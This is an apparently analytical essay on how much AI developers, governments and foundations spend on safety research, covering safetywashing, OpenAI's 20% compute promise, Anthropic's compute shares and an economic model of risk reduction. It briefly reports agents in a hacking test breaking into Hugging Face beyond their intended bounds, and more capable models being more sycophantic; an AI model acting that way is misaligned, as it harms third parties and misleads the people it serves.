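| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favors | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four rows are at least as close to general capability as one ordinary capability test is to another. A developer could improve on all four by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

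These results support both sides. People who dismiss the spending gap can argue that capability spending produces some of what the public wants from safety research, so a small safety budget doesn't necessarily mean an unsafe model. But the more capable models were more sycophantic, so spending only on capability would probably have made sycophancy worse. And if developers count work on the first four properties as safety research, they overstate safety's share of their spending.

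The models in the study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are long out of date. A correlation across models can't show what caused the improvement, since companies that could afford large models may also have done more safety training. The result also depends heavily on the metric. On the same questions, Ren and colleagues used two measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other only 20.1%.

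Pachocki gives a more recent example of capability and safety rising together. He says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He also says Astra is the first model to benefit from some important alignment advances that OpenAI had long worked on, so the improvement probably didn't come from scale alone.

### Whether people and ideas are scarcer than money

Very small groups have done some of the most valuable work in AI. According to the column in Mint, one person wrote most of the constitution that guides Anthropic's model Claude, and a core team of about a dozen, at a company of roughly 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on protein folding. The columnist treats such numbers as a sign of thin investment, but another reading is that a few people with good ideas can matter more than a large budget. If few such people work on safety,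 doubling the budget may mostly raise their salaries, or pay for weaker projects that take up their time.

This argument is strongest over a year or two, because training a good researcher takes longer than ordering chips. Over a longer period, a bigger budget creates jobs that attract people. Companies could also look outside the field of AI. David Robinson, who left a job on safety transparency at OpenAI, argues that AI companies should draw on experts from fields such as nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. These experts know how to build systems in which one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. They probably can't explain how a language model comes to have goals, so they would help with containment and monitoring sooner than with basic alignment research.

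Money now also buys labor in the form of AI agents. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, and the heaviest users over $7,000. A safety researcher with a small compute budget now has fewer agents as well as fewer chips. However, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning is a very small part of the work they give agents. The judgment to choose a good experiment remains scarce, and agents make it more valuable because each choice directs more work.

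Pachocki's account of capability research is also a reason not to treat ideas and money as separate. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and says that meaningful progress on them tends to go with access to compute. If safety research works similarly, giving it too few chips would also leave it with fewer new ideas. Economists have only rough estimates of how well compute turns into safety progress.

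### Whether time is what is short

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argues that fully addressing the risks now takes more than "investing in risk prevention", and that developers must also improve capabilities more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

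Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons for slowing the pace of AI development. First, AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. Second, in July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wants the time to improve operations, alignment, interpretability, and testing.

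Pachocki believes that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

A made-up example shows when money can substitute for time. Suppose a monitoring method for the next model requires 90 units of compute for one month, or the equivalent spread over a longer period. A developer that gives safety 5 units will need 18 months. If the next model is due in six months, the developer can delay it by a year or raise safety's allocation to 15 units. But suppose the method also needs three successive rounds of training a model, watching how it behaves in use and correcting the method, and each round takes four months. The work then takes at least a year, however much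 the developer spends. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on safety research having many steps that more money can't shorten. The need to study each generation of models before the next arrives suggests that it does.

A safety share also leaves out delays made for safety. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months may lose a lot of revenue without changing its safety share. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, and a measure based on compute for safety research would count those pauses for little or nothing.

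However, extra time achieves little unless companies use it to make their models safer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that companies need to use the time to put in "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing." A slowdown also depends on the leaders of other companies. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both backed Amodei. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. This would protect customers, but it would give safety researchers no extra time before the company built its next model.

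Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected one and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the idea a "Cold War playbook". A company can raise its safety budget without either leader's approval, which is a good practical reason to keep pressing for more safety spending even if time matters more.

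Kahn considers Pachocki's essay circular because it calls for slower development but also says that the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is to defend against other AI. The two aims conflict mainly where defenders need models that don't exist yet. Pachocki says there is a narrow window in which the best available models can tighten the security of critical systems. That work could continue during a slowdown. Defenses against rogue agents more capable than today's are harder to build with today's models, so there he has to choose between slowing down and training smarter models quickly.

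### Whether critics overstate the dangers

Huang thinks much of this alarm is misplaced. In Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he calls the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and suggests that some companies raise safety concerns to get regulations that favor them. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that he puts the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero. He also says Geoffrey Hinton was irresponsible to give a 10% chance of societal destruction, a number he says has no basis in science. He cites Hinton's past advice that hospitals stop training radiologists as a prediction that proved wrong.

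Huang is stricter about safety than this may suggest. He describes the Hugging Face break-in as two engineering problems: the testers failed to isolate the agents, and nobody had properly specified which ways of reaching the goal were off limits. If developers really can't contain their experiments, he says, "we have to shut the labs down". He told the same interviewer that companies already face civil and possibly criminal liability. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* quotes him on regulation: "I’m saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." He also rejects the idea that competition leaves developers no choice, since a chief executive who believes a product is unsafe can decline to launch it.

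Huang is right that Hinton's 10% is a personal judgment, but so is his own figure of zero. People can also support spending more on safety without believing in extinction. Huang's zero applies to the end of the world, while the damage Amodei fears from hijacked computers would be an economic disaster that nearly everyone survives. A $1 billion project to prevent a $1 trillion loss breaks even if it cuts the chance of that loss by a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who rejects every such project because the danger is remote has to believe the chance of the loss is below one in a thousand.

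The advice not to ship an unsafe product also fails to cover harm done before any customer is involved, such as the damage OpenAI's agents did during a test. Liability could still apply, but a company can pay only what it has. Huang also has a commercial interest in fast development, since Nvidia sells the chips. That doesn't make him wrong, and much the same is true of developers who might gain from rules that keep out smaller rivals. He is close to his opponents in supporting outside safety auditors.

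### Why a minimum share is hard to check

Even someone who thinks companies invest too little in safety may oppose a compulsory minimum, because companies can meet it by relabeling existing work as safety. In the earlier example, counting instruction-following and reliability tests as safety work raised safety's share of the developer's research compute from 9% to 18%. If a law required 15%, the developer could comply this way without reallocating any compute.

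Two training runs on the same cluster may use the same starting model, software and number of chips, even if one rewards the model for finding weaknesses in software and the other rewards it for refusing to exploit them. An inspector in the data center could count the chips, read the power meters and perhaps see which programs were running, but would have to read the data and the rules for giving rewards to tell the two runs apart.

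Even that might not settle the matter. Defenders need models that find weaknesses, so a developer could honestly call the first run safety research. Pachocki says OpenAI's most urgent goal includes building an automated AI researcher and working with it on alignment, but the same system would also speed up capability research. A rule based on a project's purpose would let a company count much of its most dangerous work as safety. A stricter rule that excludes anything helpful to capability would disqualify useful safety research, including some of the monitoring and training methods that Pachocki praises.

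Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators would help with part of this. Each frontier developer would give an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that the team could examine training methods as well as finished models. Its members could ask researchers what an experiment was for and see what happened to the results. They could catch crude relabelling fairly easily, but would find it much harder to judge a project with two honest purposes, especially before anyone knew which it would serve better. AI Futures Project's proposal to make companies publish their safety research would remove some of the reward for cheating, though it wouldn't work for findings that are dangerous to publish.

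A regulator could require results, such as minimum scores on safety tests, instead of a share of spending. But a developer could have reached minimum scores on many of the tests in Ren and colleagues' table just by training a larger model. The regulator would have to choose tests that capability alone doesn't improve, and Ren and colleagues found it difficult to predict which tests those would be. It would therefore need to measure for itself how closely each test's scores correlate with capability, and repeat this as models changed.

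## What developers, governments and foundations spend on safety

The most useful published figure on safety spending covers one week at one company. The other evidence consists of a promise OpenAI made in 2023, outsiders' counts of staff and papers, and rough dollar estimates. These sources use different totals, so people who quote very different ratios of capability to safety spending may not disagree about the facts.

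### One week at Anthropic

From July 13 to 20, 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety and roughly 16 times as much for capability research. The 6% covers alignment, interpretability and evaluation but leaves out work that served safety and capability equally.

A week is a short time in AI research, where one large training run can occupy chips for months. Suppose safety gets 6 of 100 units of research compute and a single capability run gets 30. If the company halts that run and leaves its chips idle, safety's share rises to 6 in 70, or 8.6%, though safety researchers have no more compute than before. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the July week was typical. Anthropic says it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, and it plans to have the figures monitored by outside evaluators working inside the company. Repeated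 measurements, checked by people with access to the systems, would be much better evidence than the first one alone.

Journalists have interpreted a second figure from the same week, 12%, in conflicting ways. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that safety's share rose to 12% in research carried out by AI. Infobae and The Indian Express reported the same. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. Ghaffary wrote for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

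Soni's reading is very probably right. It appeared on the day of publication, other reporters shared it, and it explains where Ghaffary's range came from. The EconoTimes article came out five weeks later, and no other report shares its reading. Ghaffary's version is imprecise because the total was research compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers, and because monitoring is only part of what Anthropic means by safety work.

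The 12% is therefore safety's share of AI-driven research compute only, and the 6% already includes that work. AI-driven research can have used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of half is the entire 6%. If it used a quarter, AI-driven safety work took 3 of every 100 units of research compute, and other safety work took 3 of the remaining 75, or 4%. Perhaps safety teams hand more of their experiments to agents than capability teams do, or perhaps people still direct the biggest capability runs themselves, which would lower safety's share of the remaining compute. Either way, citing 12% as Anthropic's commitment to safety doubles the real figure.

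A compute share also gives almost no weight to work that needs little compute. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition of capability work that a law or voluntary agreement could use to limit it. They treat activities that need little computation as negligible, and they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work escape the limit. Both choices make sense for limiting capability work, but they would be poor choices for measuring how seriously a company takes safety. Writing the constitution that guides Claude, for instance, took a great deal of thought and probably very little compute.

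Some other figures in circulation are hypothetical. In the example disclosure in Dean and Larsen's proposal, 64% of all compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research, so other research gets about 6% of research compute. This matches Anthropic's figure, but a hypothetical example is not evidence that the figure is accurate. Their example of a slower allocation gives 19% to capability research and 11% to other research, so 37% of research compute goes to work that doesn't advance capabilities. That is slightly more than the one third that Bengio and colleagues asked for, and about six times what Anthropic reported.

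### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI aimed to solve the problem within four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured, over the same period.

Less than a year later, Sutskever and Leike had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. By these accounts, the team's regular budget was far below the promise, and senior managers routinely turned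 down its flex requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

One of these people said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. The team didn't know whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The difference is large. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. The table shows how many of them the team would have had each year under three interpretations of the promise.

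| Interpretation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

In 2026 The New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is far below the first interpretation and well below the second, but it is consistent with the third, under which OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still kept its word by 2027. It is hard to believe anyone who joined the team understood the offer that way, since a group with four years to solve a problem can't do much with chips that arrive in the fourth year.

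In a 2024 letter to US senators, OpenAI said it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to AI safety over several years. It said the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that it was still upholding it. The original announcement partly supports this, because it called Superalignment the company's chief basic research bet and said many other teams would contribute. But it also said the compute was for aligning AI much smarter than people. Filters and tests for current products would count as "AI safety" in the letter, but most of them wouldn't count toward that original goal.

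Kahn's sources were all anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and they knew the dispute mainly from the team's side. They disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned, while another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote under his own name that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI's letter to the senators gives no figure for what the team received. The team very likely got much less than the public had been led to expect. Nobody can say whether OpenAI broke the literal promise until July 2027, and perhaps not even then without a published method of counting.

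By that date the promise will cost very little to keep, because OpenAI tied it to the compute it had in July 2023. Anthropic's spending shows how quickly a fixed base shrinks relative to current costs. It spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and 20% of that is about $87 million. In the third quarter of 2026 alone it spent nearly $10 billion, so the same $87 million would be less than 1% of that quarter's costs. A promise like this keeps its value only if the developer states it as a share of current compute, as Anthropic's 6% is.

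### How OpenAI has divided its compute since

OpenAI's researchers still have to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to the Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Over several months, researchers who didn't work on language models often had their requests refused or got too little to test their ideas. The teams behind the company's image and video generators also felt neglected. The refusals of 2023 and 2024 therefore look less like hostility to safety in particular and more like the usual treatment of work far from the main product. But OpenAI had set aside the 20% so that one team wouldn't have to compete for chips.

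Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the newspaper's account and said that long-term, foundational research still took most of the company's compute and investment. Such research includes a great deal of capability work, and Chen's own example of where it leads is an automated researcher, so his statement is not specifically about safety.

When a company restricts a model for safety reasons, it can allocate more chips to other models. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI moved its model Astra into more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking skills. Over the following week, the GPUs (AI chips) allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

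If the 17.2% increase replaced 85% of what Astra lost, the other models must have had nearly three times as many GPUs as Astra beforehand, so Astra had about a quarter of the total. The total then fell by only about 2%. OpenAI kept almost all its chips running while greatly reducing its use of one risky class of models. The figures show which models the chips moved to but not what the work was for, so some of it may have been safety research. Still, nothing in the episode suggests that restricting a capability project frees compute for safety unless the company decides to use it that way.

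OpenAI also pays for safeguards that would not be counted in the share of resources it devotes to safety research. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a new monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute cost of the riskiest work. This surcharge applies only to the work the system covers and is unrelated to the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023.

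### Counting people

The estimate of 119 safety staff at Anthropic came from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that a Bloomberg Opinion columnist had asked to count safety staff at four developers. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to the column in Mint, it found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of their estimated combined workforce of 11,000 or more. Anthropic employed nearly a third of the 373.

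The count could be too low or too high. It probably missed some engineers whose job titles don't mention safety, and three of the four companies said it was too low. But Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. Many of these people may not be employees.

The 11,000 also includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who do neither kind of research. If half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, the same 373 people would be 6.8% of them. But if one third of all staff worked on safety, Glass.ai must have missed nine out of ten safety workers. Even a search of public profiles is unlikely to undercount by that much, unless a company counts everyone whose job involves any safety work.

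There are also a few reports on safety staffing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that of about 30 people there who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 remained that August. This is one former employee's tally of a loosely defined group, and it leaves out new hires. Two years later, when reporters from The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That’s not, like, a thing." Tech Brew says the company has closed most of its safety teams. OpenAI still does alignment research, as its chief scientist's essay makes clear, so a team's closure doesn't show that its work has stopped.

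Anthropic has recently been moving staff toward safety work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company first moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These moves are probably separate from the transfer of about 150 product engineers to security work that began in April.

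The latest transfer alone would nearly double Anthropic's safety staff if Glass.ai's figure of 119 was about right, but the proportional increase is smaller if, as Anthropic says, that figure was much too low. Many of these people came from capability teams. Moving an experienced pretraining engineer to safety slows capability work as well as speeding up safety work, while hiring a new safety researcher only speeds up safety work.

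But some of their new work would be hard to classify. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun to replace outside software with its own. This work protects the company's trade secrets as well as the public, and it falls outside the three kinds of work that news reports list under the 6%. A large shift of people into security could therefore leave Anthropic's published safety share almost unchanged.

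Anthropic is also testing a policy that gives safety researchers first use of its best models. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security staff can use it as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Headcounts and yearly averages of compute would show little of this advantage, which could matter a good deal if AI agents do most of the work.

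### Counting papers

Outsiders can count papers more easily than any other output, but papers are probably the worst guide to spending. The comparison of company publications described earlier covered 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Its fitted curves show safety's share of publications rising over time at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling markedly at Anthropic.

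The fall at Anthropic is the most surprising result, but much of it may well come from how posts were counted. Anthropic publishes many of its safety findings on a separate alignment site, which the count left out. Its main site carries more and more posts about products such as its coding agent, so the share of safety posts there could drop by half even while the safety team grew.

Paper counts can exaggerate safety's share of a company's research. Companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, since rivals would copy it, but they release more of their safety findings, which are less commercially sensitive. Suppose a developer completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year, and publishes 10 of the capability projects and 8 of the safety projects. Safety is then 10% of its projects but 44% of its papers. Google DeepMind also publishes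 a lot of scientific work that has little to do with language models, which makes safety's share of its papers look smaller.

Bengio and colleagues estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Corporate secrecy matters less for this estimate because universities publish most of what they do. But the figure describes the whole field in 2023, not any one company's budget.

### An estimate in dollars

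Anthropic doesn't disclose in its draft prospectus how much it spends on safety research, and says the returns on its safety investments are unclear, according to The Indian Express (2026). The newspaper also reports from the public filing that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier.

The next step is to remove the compute that served customers. By the estimate from Tom's Hardware cited earlier, paying customers accounted for at most 27% of these costs. That leaves 73%, but this remainder includes free access to Claude, which took up to another 7% and isn't research. Taking out both leaves 66% for training, research and internal use:

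$8.95 billion × 0.66 × 0.06 ≈ $0.35 billion

If research took 73%, the result is $0.39 billion. Research may have taken more than 66%, since the two customer shares are upper limits, but even 100% would give only $0.54 billion. So Anthropic probably spent around $350 million to $400 million on compute for safety research in those six months, if several assumptions hold.

The weakest assumption is that safety's share had been the same since January, because the 6% comes from a week in July, after the half-year had ended. The calculation also assumes that a unit of safety compute costs as much as any other unit. If safety teams get older chips, as Superalignment reportedly did at OpenAI, the real cost is lower. The 66% includes some internal use that isn't research, such as lawyers and accountants working with Claude, and excluding it would also lower the estimate. Counting projects that help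 safety and capability equally, which Anthropic leaves out, would raise it.

The July week falls in the third quarter, when Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion. If serving customers took the same proportion of that as before, safety compute came to about $0.4 billion in those three months, as much as in the previous six. Safety's budget can therefore grow very fast in dollars while its share stays the same, so a company's claims of growth and its critics' complaints about the share can both be true.

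None of these figures includes salaries. If each of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted at Anthropic cost $1 million a year, an assumed but not unreasonable figure, they would add $60 million to the half-year's spending. If there were really four times as many, they would add $240 million and make up about 40% of the safety budget. Better information about staff would therefore improve the estimate almost as much as better information about chips.

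### Money from outside the companies

Worldwide spending on AI safety includes grants from foundations such as Coefficient Giving, the budgets of public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and AI companies' own spending. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, estimates the total at about $700 million to $1.25 billion a year. It compares this with more than $100 billion a year invested in capabilities and gives a ratio of roughly 100 to 1 to 150 to 1, though the page notes that the result depends heavily on what counts as safety spending.

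The estimate is shaky because the wiki's own figures give different ratios. Dividing $100 billion by the two ends of the range gives 80 to 1 and 143 to 1. Elsewhere, the wiki puts current safety spending at about $500 million a year, which would make the ratio 200 to 1.

The wiki's total also fits badly with Anthropic's disclosure. At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic's compute for safety research alone would cost about $0.7 billion a year, which equals the bottom of the wiki's range for the world total. Even at the top of the range, only about $0.5 billion would be left for OpenAI, Google and all other companies, governments and foundations. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone would exceed the top of the range. Either the wiki's total leaves out most of the compute that companies use for safety, or the industry has grown so much that the total is out of date.

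In both cases, the balance between developers' own safety spending and outside funding has probably shifted. If companies' safety budgets grow with their compute, foundations and governments will fund a shrinking share of safety research unless their spending grows as quickly. That would concern anyone who accepts the argument about externalities, because outside funders can pay for work that earns a company nothing. A dollar from them may matter more than a dollar from a developer, a difference that a worldwide total doesn't reflect.

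### Why the ratios are so far apart

The same facts can produce a ratio of 16 to 1 or one several times larger, depending on which spending is counted on each side. The table uses the lower estimate of Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026, $0.35 billion. The company's total operating expenses for that period were about $17 billion, the sum of its $16.3 billion in revenue and its $693 million operating loss.

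| What is compared | Amounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability research and safety research, by compute | 94% and 6% | 16 to 1 |
| All of Anthropic's compute costs and its safety compute | $8.95 billion and $0.35 billion | 25 to 1 |
| Other staff and safety staff at four companies, from Glass.ai's count | about 10,600 and 373 | 28 to 1 |
| All of Anthropic's operating expenses and its safety compute | $17 billion and $0.35 billion | 48 to 1 |
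| Worldwide capability investment and safety spending, from EA Crux Project | $100 billion and $0.7 to $1.25 billion | 80 to 1 up to 143 to 1 |

Only the first row compares the two kinds of research directly. The second and fourth count the cost of serving customers as capability spending, and the fourth also compares a capability figure that includes everyone's salary with a safety figure that includes no salaries. The last row's figure could be higher because it covers companies that may do far less safety work than Anthropic, but it probably also omits much of the safety work that companies do.

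Ratios in the thousands come from comparing ten years of spending with one year of safety work. According to a tally by The New York Times, Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centers over the coming decade. That is more than 1,100 times a year of its safety compute at the rate of early 2026, and about 10,000 times $80 million of grants. Spreading the $807 billion over the decade lowers the first ratio to about 114 to 1, but this still compares what Anthropic expects to spend in the 2030s with what it spent on safety in 2026.

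A ratio of 10,000 to 1 would mean that developers spent $10 million on safety for every $100 billion they invested in capabilities. By the estimate above, Anthropic spends that much on compute for safety research in less than a week. A ratio that high can be accurate only if "safety" means something much narrower than Anthropic's definition, such as research on controlling AI far more intelligent than people. Someone who thinks only this research matters could defend the narrower definition, but would have to add up the spending project by project, because no company publishes a total for it.

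## How much safety spending would be worth its cost

A ratio of 16 to 1 between capability and safety research could be far too high or about right. Judging it requires knowing how much harm an extra dollar of safety research would prevent, and what preventing that harm is worth. Economists have a standard way to value a lower risk of death, but they know much less about how far safety research lowers that risk.

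### What a lower risk of death is worth

To decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, US agencies use the value of a statistical life, usually about $10 million. The figure reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million and, on average, save one life. The newsletter Platypus Economics applies this test to airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, well below the $10 million that agencies consider worth spending.

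In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic, applies the same value to AI. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US's yearly output (GDP) of about $85,000 a person. But people would face this risk only once, over perhaps 10 to 20 years. Spread over that period, the $100,000 would justify spending 5 to 10% of income a year if the money removed the whole risk.

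Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. His main calculation counts only people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on catastrophic risks, even without special concern for the distant future.

### Jones's formula and results

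In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, then faces a single risk of extinction. The best division satisfies

safety spending ÷ consumption = η × δ × v

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a person consumes $56,000 a year, v is about 180. If η is 0.01 and δ is 1%, safety spending should be 1.8% of consumption.

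That is only a rough figure, because η changes as spending rises. For the full calculation Jones assumes a particular relation between spending and risk, which can be written as

remaining risk = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^G]

G is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP. δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything on safety, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and spending continues for ten years. Jones chose the values of φ and ξ without data because none exist.

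With these values, the best level of spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
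| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and only 13% of runs gave zero. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones told his business school, Stanford GSB (2026).

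### A problem with the yearly figures

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life that Jones starts from. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half a percentage point of risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $50,000 a person, or about 6% of GDP a year for ten years, so nobody should pay more than that for it. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person and cut the risk by a third of a point, which is worth about $33,000.

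The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year when he calculates the cost. The rough figure of 1.8% has the same problem and should probably be about 0.2% a year.

Counting the cost in all ten years reduces the baseline recommended spending to zero, because even the first dollar would save only about 40 cents' worth of lives. Jones's broader claim could still hold if the risk is higher or the spending is more effective, and both are plausible. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a 5% risk and the other baseline values unchanged, the corrected calculation supports spending about 8% of GDP a year.

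In the baseline, Jones also makes a very pessimistic assumption about safety research, that halving the removable risk would take a full year of US GDP (about $29 trillion). If halving it costs much less, safety spending is worthwhile even at a 1% risk, though the best amount may be a small fraction of GDP.

### What governments have paid to prevent extinction

Even with correct arithmetic, it is unclear whether people value avoiding extinction in this way. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) compares Jones's figures with spending on asteroid defense. An asteroid strike, like an AI disaster, could kill everyone, and one country's spending on prevention protects all the others. She estimates that the United States spends about $3 billion over ten years to cut the chance that an asteroid destroys its population by 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that is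 about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the value she takes from Jones's exercise. If the value of life is cut to a tenth, even Jones's uncorrected formula gives a best level of safety spending of zero in the baseline.

Only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey thought that NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defense, so there is little sign that Americans object to paying for it, though they might regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier suggests that the public finds it hard to judge small probabilities and therefore puts little pressure on politicians. Countries also have a reason to wait for others to act, and hardly any outside the United States and Europe spend meaningful amounts on asteroid defense. Chevalier's comparison probably predicts what governments will spend on AI risk better than it shows what they should spend.

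In Jones's model, safety spending reduces consumption but doesn't change the pace of AI development. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York pointed out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect development. Slowing AI delays its benefits, and that delay can cost much more than researchers' salaries. Lashkari also asked about catastrophes that kill nobody, such as a few people gaining lasting control over everyone else. The value of a statistical life can't measure the harm from such catastrophes.

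Lashkari's slides put US spending on climate change at roughly 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP, so there is a precedent for spending 1% on a long-term danger. They also put total US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time. A safety budget of that size would therefore have equaled all US investment in AI, and developers could hardly have paid for it by moving money between their own teams.

### Safety compute in one developer's budget

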